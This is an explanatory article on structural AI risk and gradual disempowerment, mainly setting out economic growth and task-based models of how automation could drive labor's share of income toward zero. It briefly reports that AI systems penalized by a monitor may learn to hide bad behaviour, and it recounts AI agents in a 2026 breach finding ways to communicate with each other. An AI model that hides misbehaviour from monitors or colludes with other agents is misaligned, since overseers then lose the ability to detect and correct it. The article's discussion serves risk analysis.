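# Formal economic and evolutionary models as substitutes for experiments on structural AI risk

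## What structural AI risk is and why it resists experiments

Structural AI risk arises from the incentives and institutions around artificial intelligence rather than from one system's malfunction or one person's misuse. A developer adds to it by cutting safety tests because a rival is about to release a product, as does a company that replaces its staff with software because its competitors already have. The result can be one that nobody wanted, even if everyone acts sensibly and every AI system works as its makers intended. Researchers cannot reproduce this process in a laboratory because it involves whole markets and governments. Much of what they say about it therefore rests on formal models, which are mathematical arguments from economics, evolutionary biology and game theory.

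### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents, the two kinds into which AI risks are often sorted. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video for political ends. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both descriptions cover only the last link in the causal chain. To identify a structural risk, one can imagine changing a single agent, for example by denying a malicious user access or making an engineer more careful. If the danger would fall sharply, misuse or accident describes it well, but if it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever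 set the snow moving.

One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive moves into a general war. Historians still dispute this account. If it is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as their builders intended.

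Their other main example is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The death counts as an accident by the one-agent test, since a single engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. But the case is also partly structural, because the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

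A more recent definition comes from Google DeepMind, where Dafoe now works. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behavior, or to one system's goals or safety controls, would have prevented. They accept that real cases mix the categories. They leave structural risks out of their safety plan on the grounds that each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer cannot supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside inspection of AI companies, also does not design its list of risks around structural ones, such as the slow loss of human skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), among others, uses "systemic" for much the same thing.

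### Gradual disempowerment

The main example in this literature is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these institutions have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers. Once machines do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less, and votes and consumer choices lose some of their force. Decision-makers who keep humans in place are replaced by those who do not. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for a state to protect its citizens'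 economic position. Ordinary competition is enough to drive this process, even if no AI plans it or seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could even end in human extinction. However, their argument relies in part on the separate claim that people who lose income also lose political influence, which needs its own support.

### Why nobody can run the experiment

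The economists Kydland and Prescott define an economic experiment in *The Computational Experiment* (1994) as placing people in a chosen environment and recording their behavior over time. They call doing this to a national economy "obviously not practical".

Tests on a single AI system come much closer to the ideal. Shah and colleagues describe the usual kind. Testers write tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability, set the score at which the capability would matter, and see whether the model reaches it. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, and a team of attackers tries to get past them, with advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. The testers can repeat a task from the same starting point as often as they like to even out luck, and they can run a copy of the model without a safeguard as a control. In a well-run test, the model cannot change the rules, and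 the testers get an answer soon enough to act on it.

That last condition does not always hold in tests. Shah and colleagues warn that a system penalized in training for whatever its monitor catches may learn to hide its bad behavior. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu recounts the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents that should have worked independently found ways to communicate. But a tester who finds such a fault can fix the setup and start again.

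There is only one world economy, and researchers cannot rerun its history. Countries that adopt AI at different speeds offer some comparison, but they trade and compete with each other, so fast adopters' choices affect slow adopters and make them a poor control group. The loss of human authority could also take decades, and if it is irreversible, a result confirming it would arrive too late to use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people might not notice the decline until human authority had already gone.

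Extending past trends is an unreliable alternative to experiments, because people also change their behavior when their circumstances change. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, illustrated the problem with American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and on the fourth it often kicks the ball away. Sargent imagined a forecaster who had watched the Houston Oilers kick on almost every fourth down in their own half for a season. That record would predict the next game very well, but it would fail if the league began allowing six downs, because the team would no longer have the same reason to kick on the fourth. Economists had made the same mistake. Their standard models from the late 1960s failed to predict how the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s would affect output, employment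 and prices. Machines that could do most human work would likewise change the conditions under which employers, voters and governments make decisions, all at the same time.

Researchers have data on individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It connects these patterns to society-wide disempowerment by arguing that teams of humans and AI whose output no longer reflects human values might still be more efficient than purely human teams, and so take over economically important work. Conversation records can help researchers tell whether output drifts from human values, but not whether such teams would outcompete purely human ones.

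Expert judgment is another substitute for experiments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carry on as now. They put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, and rated competitive dynamics and the centralization of power among the most severe. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on that scale, so the term includes events much less severe than a loss of human control. A panel's percentage is also hard to dispute in detail because it comes without a step-by-step argument that a critic could check.

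### What a formal model does instead

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually equations, from which the modeler deduces conclusions. The philosophy article *Modeling* describes the method as surrogate reasoning, in which the modeler represents the thing of interest with a simpler stand-in and then analyzes the stand-in. The Chicago economist Robert Lucas, in *What Economists Do*, called himself and many of his colleagues storytellers, "creators of makebelieve economic systems". Kydland and Prescott build such an economy as a computer program and compute what its inhabitants would do.

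A hammer factory makes a small example. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a manufacturer who wants to keep a loyal staff until a competitor buys robots that make hammers for less. The story becomes a model once someone writes down what it takes for granted:

1. Every customer buys the cheapest hammer.
2. A hammer costs *h* to make with human workers and *m* with robots, any firm can buy the robots, and *m* < *h*.

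Human workers therefore end up making no hammers. Suppose a hammer costs $10 to make with human workers (*h*) and $6 with robots (*m*). A firm with human workers has to charge at least $10 to avoid a loss. A rival with robots can charge $9, take every customer and earn $3 on each hammer, so the first firm must switch to robots or close, whatever its owner prefers. Competition among the robot firms then pushes the price down to $6.

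The costs *h* and *m* are parameters, numbers that the modeler fixes in advance. The final state, in which several firms all use robots and charge $6, is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If only one owner went back to human workers, that firm would lose $4 on every hammer sold at $6, and would lose every customer at a higher price. The players may not like the equilibrium they reach. All the owners might have preferred to keep their staff, but changing one owner's mind would not change the outcome, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by a structural cause.

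Calibration means choosing a model's numbers from outside data or judgment, without testing its conclusion. Here a modeler might take *h* from factory accounts and *m* from the robot maker's price list. Kydland and Prescott compare calibration to marking a thermometer. The thermometer maker writes 0 at the mercury's level in ice water and 100 at its level in boiling water, and relies on the theory that mercury expands evenly in between. Using a model of full automation, in which machines can do every task that people can, is like reading the thermometer far above the top mark, where nobody has checked the scale.

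Writing a model also forces a choice of definitions. "Losing influence" could mean many things, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) settles on one for the case of a single person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = (value the person could secure with no adviser) − (expected value of the course the person follows with one)

The formula measures value by the person's initial goals. If someone could reach 10 alone but can expect only 7 under the AI's influence, disempowerment is 3. A helpful adviser can make the figure negative. This precision makes proofs possible, but it also excludes some important cases. An AI that slowly changed what the person wanted would be a serious problem, and the paper leaves that case for future work. For large systems with a lot of feedback, where proofs are difficult, researchers favor computer simulation, as Pilditch (2024)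 notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*.

### Three families of model and three questions

Growth models, which economists built to explain how output rises over time, track the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) as machines take over more tasks. Selection arguments come from evolutionary theory and concern which kinds of AI spread when firms and states copy whatever performs best. The fear is that AI with less human supervision or fewer limits will spread most widely. Game theory models describe rivals whose results depend on each other's choices, such as developers who could gain speed by spending less on safety or armies that could do so by handing decisions to AI.

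The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Basu uses it to explain why AI companies each pursuing their own interest may produce the worst outcome for everyone. Delegating decisions to AI can have a similar result. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher who has modeled the erosion of human agency with the mathematician Alvin Moon, observes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that each act of delegation may make sense while millions of them leave no human really deciding anything.

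AI developers already rely on such models. Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that automated research sets off a phase of accelerating growth, which they consider plausible because of research on economic growth models. It therefore matters how far we can trust these models, and three questions apply to each.

The hammer factory model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, and anyone can check the arithmetic. In a longer model, an error in the algebra can go unnoticed, or the proof can depend on an assumption the modeler never wrote down.

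Robustness analysis checks whether a conclusion still holds when a model's assumptions change. Suppose a fifth of customers insist on hammers made by people and will pay up to $12. A firm with human workers can charge them $11, earn $1 on each hammer and stay open, so human workers keep a fifth of the market. Or suppose the government taxes every robot-made hammer $5. The robot firms' cost rises to $11, and human workers get the whole market back. The bleak conclusion therefore depended on customers not caring who made their hammers and on the government not intervening.

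Only evidence can show whether a model's assumptions hold in the world, and most of that evidence comes from economies in which people still do most of the work. Kydland and Prescott trusted standard growth theory for questions about countries with reasonably stable institutions, where it had a good record. They wrote that it "fails spectacularly" on economic development, where institutions change.

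## Growth models in which labor's share of income falls to zero

Labor's share of income depends on how scarce human work is relative to the other inputs to production. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses this to explain economic history. Before the Industrial Revolution, the scarce input was land. The population grew until one more worker on the same fields added only enough food to keep that worker alive, so wages stayed near subsistence. Growth then came to depend on technology and machines, which an economy can keep adding, and labor became the scarce input. Output in advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and average pay rose with it.

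Korinek writes the next stage as a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labor, and M is machines that can do anything people can, from computers running AI to robots. The formula for today's economy has L alone in place of L + M, and in it more capital makes each worker more valuable. Once M is added to L, every new machine competes with workers, and factories can build machines much faster than families can raise children.

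The formula describes the end of a process in which machines gradually take over work. Economists use task-based models to study how that process unfolds.

### Output made from tasks

A task-based model splits all work into tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. Joseph Zeira, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach to study ordinary automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends it to the point where machines take over the last tasks. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can.

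The tasks in these models are very small. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, reading the expressions on students' faces and so on. At this level of detail, a new job only recombines old tasks, which weakens a common argument that automation won't harm workers because technology creates new jobs. Someone who writes prompts for an AI system still defines a goal, types, reads and evaluates, all of which people did before such systems existed.

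Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though most people find walking easier. At any moment there is a threshold, the automation index I. Machines can do every task below it and no task above it. Φ(I), or Φ for short, is the share of all tasks that lie below the threshold. In those tasks a unit of capital does exactly as much as a worker:

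- below the threshold, task output = capital + labor
- above the threshold, task output = labor

The tasks then combine into total output in a way that depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms cut their use of labor relative to machines by about 5%, so labor's share of their spending rises. If σ is 2, they cut it by about 20%, and labor's share falls. Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. When inputs are gross complements, the one that grows scarcer takes a rising share of income.

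Korinek and Suh assume that tasks are gross complements. A hospital cannot make up for missing nurses by keeping better records. With r = (σ − 1)/σ, their production function is

Y = A × [∫ y(i)^r dΦ(i)]^(1/r)

where y(i) is the amount of task i. Apart from the factor A, this is an average over all tasks in which the tasks in shortest supply weigh most. For σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean. If half the tasks get 10 units each and the other half get 1, the ordinary average is 5.5 but the harmonic mean is only 1.8. As long as people alone can do some of the tasks, this weighting works in their favor, because their tasks are the ones in short supply.

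### The point at which labor stops being scarce

Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. As automation advances, the same capital has to cover more tasks while the same workers crowd into fewer. The two amounts become equal when

Φ = K/(K + L)

Below this level, labor is scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Above it, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks require, so some return to automated tasks alongside the machines. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable, so each earns A, and output is A × (K + L).

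In a simple example, the economy has four units of capital for each worker, A = 1 and σ = 0.5. The production function then reduces to Y = 1/(Φ²/4 + (1 − Φ)²), and the wage is the output that one more worker would add.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
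| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

In this model, automation raises wages at first, because plentiful capital takes over some tasks and frees workers for the ones that hold production back. Once about 55% of tasks are automated, the crowding of workers into the remaining tasks outweighs this gain. At 80%, wages are back where they started, although output is five times as high and people still do a fifth of all tasks.

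Korinek and Suh work through a case with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2. Wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. The 80% threshold depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. Stronger complementarity between tasks does not change the threshold, but it makes the drop in wages more abrupt.

### The race between automation and capital

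The table holds capital fixed, but automation raises the return on capital, which encourages people to save and invest. The added capital makes labor scarce again. If capital in the example doubled to eight units per worker while automation stayed at 80%, the wage would rise from 1.0 to about 2.8. The long-run wage therefore depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

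In Korinek and Suh's model, a household that looks ahead decides how much to save. When machines do nearly all the work, its capital grows in the long run at the rate

G = (A − ρ − δ)/η

A is now what a unit of capital produces in a year (0.5 in their simulations), δ is the rate at which capital wears out (0.1), ρ is the household's impatience (0.04), and η is its dislike of uneven consumption (2). With these numbers, G is 18% a year.

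The speed of automation depends partly on progress in computing, which raises the threshold I by a constant percentage g each year. It also depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Korinek and Suh first suppose that complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, a curve with an endless tail. The share of tasks that only people can do then shrinks by a constant percentage each year without ever reaching zero. This percentage is λg, where a small λ means a thick tail with many very complex tasks. Three outcomes are possible, and the percentages below apply their formulas to the numbers above:

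- If λg is at most (1 − σ)G, or 9% a year, wages grow forever at the rate λg/(1 − σ). The labor share settles at a positive level.
- If λg is between 9% and 18%, wages still grow forever, at the rate (G − λg)/σ, but the supply of capital now holds them back.
- If λg is above 18%, automation outruns capital. Labor stops being scarce for good, and wages sink to A.

Wages can rise forever under a thick tail because the tasks left to people run out slowly. Capital accumulates faster than automation spreads to new tasks, so human work remains the bottleneck. With these parameters, wages grow fastest when the rate of automation is 9% a year.

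For automation rates between 9% and 18%, Korinek and Suh state that the labor share converges to one, but their own growth rates imply that it converges to zero. At an automation rate of 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so wages become an ever smaller share of output. Correcting this slip does not change the wage results, but it means that in the model the labor share can fall toward zero even while wages keep rising and people still have tasks that no machine can do.

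The alternative is that complexity has an upper limit, which Korinek and Suh justify by the finite computing capacity of the human brain. At some date the threshold passes the hardest task that people can do, and from then on capital can do everything. Just before that date, a large enough capital stock could in principle have supported a very high wage, because a few tasks still needed people. Afterward the wage is A, however much people have saved. Capital keeps growing while each worker earns the same as one unit of it, so labor's share of income is L/(K + L). That is 20% with four units of capital per worker and 1% with 99.

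### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and enough capital that workers receive 66% of income. The dates for AGI come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Output grows about 2% a year. Wages nearly keep pace. |
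| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over. Growth settles at 18% a year. |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner. |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear within a few years, but an endless tail remains | Wages collapse early, then begin to recover around year 9 as capital catches up. |

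The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output. After the collapse it is 0.5, or 64% less.

The 18% growth rate deserves caution because no large economy has ever grown that fast for long and the figure follows from the chosen parameters. With A at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the formula for G gives 8%. Korinek and Suh took most of their parameters from standard practice in economics and set the rest to reproduce today's labor share, which is calibration in the sense of the thermometer example. The scenarios differ because of the distribution of task complexity, which nobody has measured. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) gives business as usual and each of the two AGI scenarios a chance of more than 10%, based on Korinek's subjective judgment.

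Some of Korinek and Suh's conclusions also change a great deal when they vary the model's assumptions. Adding an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, hurts workers most. Even if minerals account for only a tenth of income and automation proceeds at the business-as-usual rate, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Returns on additional machines keep falling because the supply of minerals can't grow with them, so people stop adding to their capital and automation overtakes it. The hopeful result for a thick tail therefore holds only if everything except labor can grow without limit.

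Automating research has the opposite effect on wages. If machines also make discoveries, A rises, and so does the wage that workers earn after the collapse. Past a certain level of automation, the equations give infinite output in finite time. Korinek and Suh expect scarce materials to prevent this, but they did not model automated research and scarce materials together. The labor share still declines in their simulation.

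A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who cares only about wage growth starts slowing automation after year 14, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. People might impose a similar limit without a planner if they insist on human judges or priests.

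In the basic model, all workers are alike. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, automation reaches them at different times. A shrinking group who can perform the most complex tasks can earn ever higher wages while everyone else earns only A.

### Restrepo's two premises

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a labor share of zero without choosing a curve for task complexity or a value for σ. His argument rests on two premises:

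1. For every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing power ("compute") can do it. This amount, α, settles at a final value above zero.
2. The total compute in the economy, Q, is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

The first premise, his definition of AGI, is that machines could do all work, though using them might not always be worth the cost. He counts the energy needed for physical work as part of compute. He also applies the premise to jobs where people value human contact, arguing that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. His example is an AI therapist that matches the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and never tires. The premise would not hold for a patient who would still want a human.

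Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If output keeps growing, either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. He suggests energy production, food, logistics, science and national security as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without the work becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics, but stresses that the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

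He proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did one such task. The number of people is limited while compute keeps growing, so the rest of the economy would expand around a fixed amount of this task. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more unit of the task would then rise without limit. Doing that unit by machine takes α units of compute, and a unit of compute does not become more valuable as compute grows more plentiful. Eventually the machine is cheaper, and a competitive firm adopts it.

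A common objection is that people will always have something to trade with machines because of comparative advantage, the principle that two trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Restrepo replies that the principle does not require both partners to specialize. A very large partner may have to make both goods itself because the small one cannot supply enough of either. Korinek adds that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but does not determine how large that gain will remain. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value.

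### From multiplying to adding

Automating the bottlenecks changes how labor and compute combine. For example, a clinic's output might be the square root of the product of record-keeping and nursing. Each unit of record-keeping takes one unit of compute, and ten nurses supply ten units of nursing. With 100 units of compute, the clinic produces √(100 × 10), or about 32. With 10,000, it produces about 316. A hundredfold increase in compute raises output only tenfold because nursing stays fixed at ten units. The extra compute also raises each nurse's wage from about 1.6 to 15.8.

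Now suppose that four units of compute can do the work of one nurse. The ten nurses are worth 40 units of compute, so the clinic has Q + 40 units to divide between its two kinds of work. It does best by devoting half to each:

output = √[(Q + 40)/2 × (Q + 40)/8] = (Q + 40)/4

The model of the clinic now adds compute and labor instead of multiplying them. With Q at 10,000, this raises output from 316 to 2,510. But four units of compute can now replace a nurse, and together they produce one unit of output, so her wage is 1, even if the clinic has 10 million units of compute. The nurses' share of income is 0.4% with 10,000 units of compute and 0.0004% with 10 million.

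Restrepo shows that the same step works for any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, the general result is

Y = p × (Q + H)

where p is the output from one more unit of compute and H is the amount of compute that would replace the whole workforce. Each worker counts toward H with the compute needed for the most demanding work that this person can do, and earns p times that amount. Workers in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than this. If they earned more, automating their work would pay. Such jobs can offer people something to do, but their wages cannot keep up with a growing economy.

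Wages can reach this state gradually or abruptly. If the clinic had the nursing software from the start, when compute was still scarce, it would leave the software unused until it had 40 units of compute. By then a nurse's wage would have risen to 1, and it would stay there. If the software arrived when the clinic already had 10,000 units, the wage would fall from 15.8 to 1 at once. Restrepo finds the same contrast in the full model. When compute is the limiting factor, total wages rise steadily, although some groups' wages fall for a while. When software is the limiting factor, wages can jump up or down, and every group's wage drops when machines become able to do the last of its tasks.

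Restrepo also lets machines do research. If compute grows at rate g and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β). With 20% growth in compute and β = 2, that is 30% a year. Growth is faster than without automated research but does not explode, whereas Korinek and Suh's equations can produce infinite output. The results differ because Korinek and Suh's economy invests part of its output in new capital for research, which raises output and then investment again. Restrepo rules out that feedback by fixing the growth of compute in advance.

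### How much compute the result needs

Since no worker can earn more than the value of the compute that would replace them, the labor share has an upper bound:

labor share ≤ H/(Q + H)

Restrepo calculates a rough value for this bound from estimates that the brain can perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion people could then perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷, compared with about 10²¹ for the world's machines, based on a 2023 estimate he cites. The bound is therefore above 99.99%, so it places practically no limit on the labor share today.

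The bound falls to 50% when machine compute equals human compute, which would take an 80,000-fold increase in machine compute on the low estimate of the brain's compute and an 8-million-fold increase on the high one. Reaching 1% would take about an 8-million-fold to 800-million-fold increase. By Restrepo's figures, machine compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and the next thousandfold increase took about 16 years. The 50% mark would be 44 to 62 years away at the earlier pace and 26 to 37 years away at the later one. He also cites an estimate that compute could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point the human contribution would be negligible on any of these assumptions.

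These figures are much less certain than the algebra. Elsewhere, Restrepo puts the low estimate for the brain at 10¹⁵, which would reduce the 80,000-fold increase to 8,000-fold. More importantly, H depends on how much compute a machine needs to do a person's work, which may be very different from what a brain uses. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation. If software could replace the average person with a thousandth of the compute assumed in the 80,000-fold figure, an 80-fold increase in machine compute would be enough. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and it describes an economy in which machines already do all the bottleneck work. It doesn't predict when that will happen or what the labor share will be before then.

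### Why wages collapse in one model and stay positive in the other

In both models, a worker ends up earning the value of the machine capacity that could replace them, although the results for wages seem to conflict. Korinek and Suh write of a collapse, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. Korinek and Suh set the capacity needed to replace a worker at one unit of capital, which earns A, while Restrepo lets it differ from worker to worker. The wage stays above zero in both models because machine capacity has other uses, so using it to replace a worker always means giving up something else it could produce.

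The two results differ mainly in what this wage is compared with. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is a fall from the high wages that people earn while they are still the bottleneck. Restrepo compares the wage with that in an economy without compute. His proof imagines a small group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AI and produce everything in the old way. If they could earn more there, in a competitive economy they would already be working that way, so wages outside must be at least as high. Korinek and Suh's model gives the same result when the comparison is with an economy without automation. In the table for four units of capital per worker, the wage is 1.0 with no automation, reaches 2.6 in between, and is 1.0 again at the end, so someone who earned 2.6 loses more than half of their wage.

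Restrepo's proof also assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy they need. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages, in which case a wage above zero might still be too low to live on.

Wages also stay up only if α stops falling, as the first premise requires. Suppose better software let the clinic replace a nurse with one unit of compute instead of four. Each unit of compute would now produce half a unit of output instead of a quarter, but employing a nurse would save only one unit of compute, so her wage would drop from 1 to 0.5. If the software kept improving without limit, her wage would approach zero.

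In both models, the labor share falls to zero because the wage stops growing after full automation while output keeps growing with the stock of machines. This result holds under large changes in how tasks combine, so it is more robust than any of the simulated dates or growth rates. But the models' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because in both the result depends on assuming that machines can do all essential work and that their number can grow without limit. In Korinek and Suh's version with an endless tail of human tasks, the first assumption fails, and the labor share stays positive if the tail is thick enough.

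A labor share of zero does not by itself make anyone poor. Korinek and Suh's model has one representative household that owns all the capital, so when its wages collapse, its total income grows faster than ever. In a real economy, people who own little capital would depend on redistribution. Korinek argues that a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers, though he expects political obstacles. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. Neither model includes a government that decides whether to redistribute.

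## Assumptions that keep the labor share up, and the data on them

Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, get a labor share of zero by assuming that machines can do all essential work. If people and machines remain different inputs, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor determines whether the labor share rises or falls as machines accumulate.

### The same growth at different elasticities

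Take an economy with two inputs, capital (K) and labor (L), and a constant elasticity of substitution σ. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, income divides according to

capital share / labor share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant. Suppose labor starts with 60% of income, so the ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67. Capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio drops to 0.0067, and labor gets about 99% of income. At σ = 1 the exponent is 0, and labor keeps its 60%. At σ = 2 the exponent is 0.5, the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7, and labor gets about 13%.

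| Elasticity (σ) | Labor share, 10 times the capital | Labor share, 100 times the capital | Wage, 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.8 | 73% | 83% | 4.9 times |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 1.25 | 49% | 37% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 4.6 times |

A small difference in elasticity can change the labor share a lot. After a hundredfold increase in capital, labor receives 83% of income if the elasticity is 0.8 and 37% if it is 1.25. The wage rises in every row, even where the labor share falls.

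### Automation when tasks are complements

As long as each task stays with either people or machines, the elasticity between capital and labor equals the elasticity between tasks. In that case, if tasks are gross complements, as Korinek and Suh assume, the top rows of the table apply, and workers receive nearly all income. Those rows cover only growth in capital while workers keep every task they had, whereas automation takes tasks away from them.

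*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives what this does to the labor share. One of its example tasks is reviewing a contract. Suppose companies spend $100 on lawyers' time for contract reviews, and then software does the same reviews for $64. With σ at 0.5, spending on a task changes with the square root of its price, so it drops from $100 to $80. The owners of the software receive all $80. If the return on capital stays the same, the other $20 goes to tasks that people still do, so workers as a group lose $100 and regain $20.

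Further price cuts help workers. If the software's price fell to $1 for the same amount of work, spending on it would drop to $10, and workers would regain $90. So complementarity protects labor well only once automated work is very cheap. The labor share falls when automation reaches new tasks faster than the price of already automated work drops.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues apply this reasoning to the US economy between 2026 and 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper but does not necessarily share its views. The model has two groups of workers. The first works in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of US workers. AI either automates a cognitive task or helps a person do it faster. By assumption, AI does not affect the tasks of the second group, which includes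 electricians and construction workers, until 2030. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to spend time looking for new ones, mostly in the second group.

The first five rows of the table are assumptions about 2030, and the rest are results. The model measures work by its 2024 wage cost.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
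| Part of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part automated rather than assisted | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
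| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the work (40% of 30%) and replaces the worker in three-quarters of those cases. In the paper's approximate formula, losing these tasks, net of new ones, cuts the labor share by 6.8% of its starting value. Cheaper automated work shifts some spending back to human work, which restores 2.0%. Demand for machines raises the rental price of capital, which lowers the share by another 1.5%. These effects bring the labor share from 60% down to about 56.4%, close to the 56.1% in the full simulation.

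In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labor receives about 45% of an economy that is 32% larger. Nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' income.

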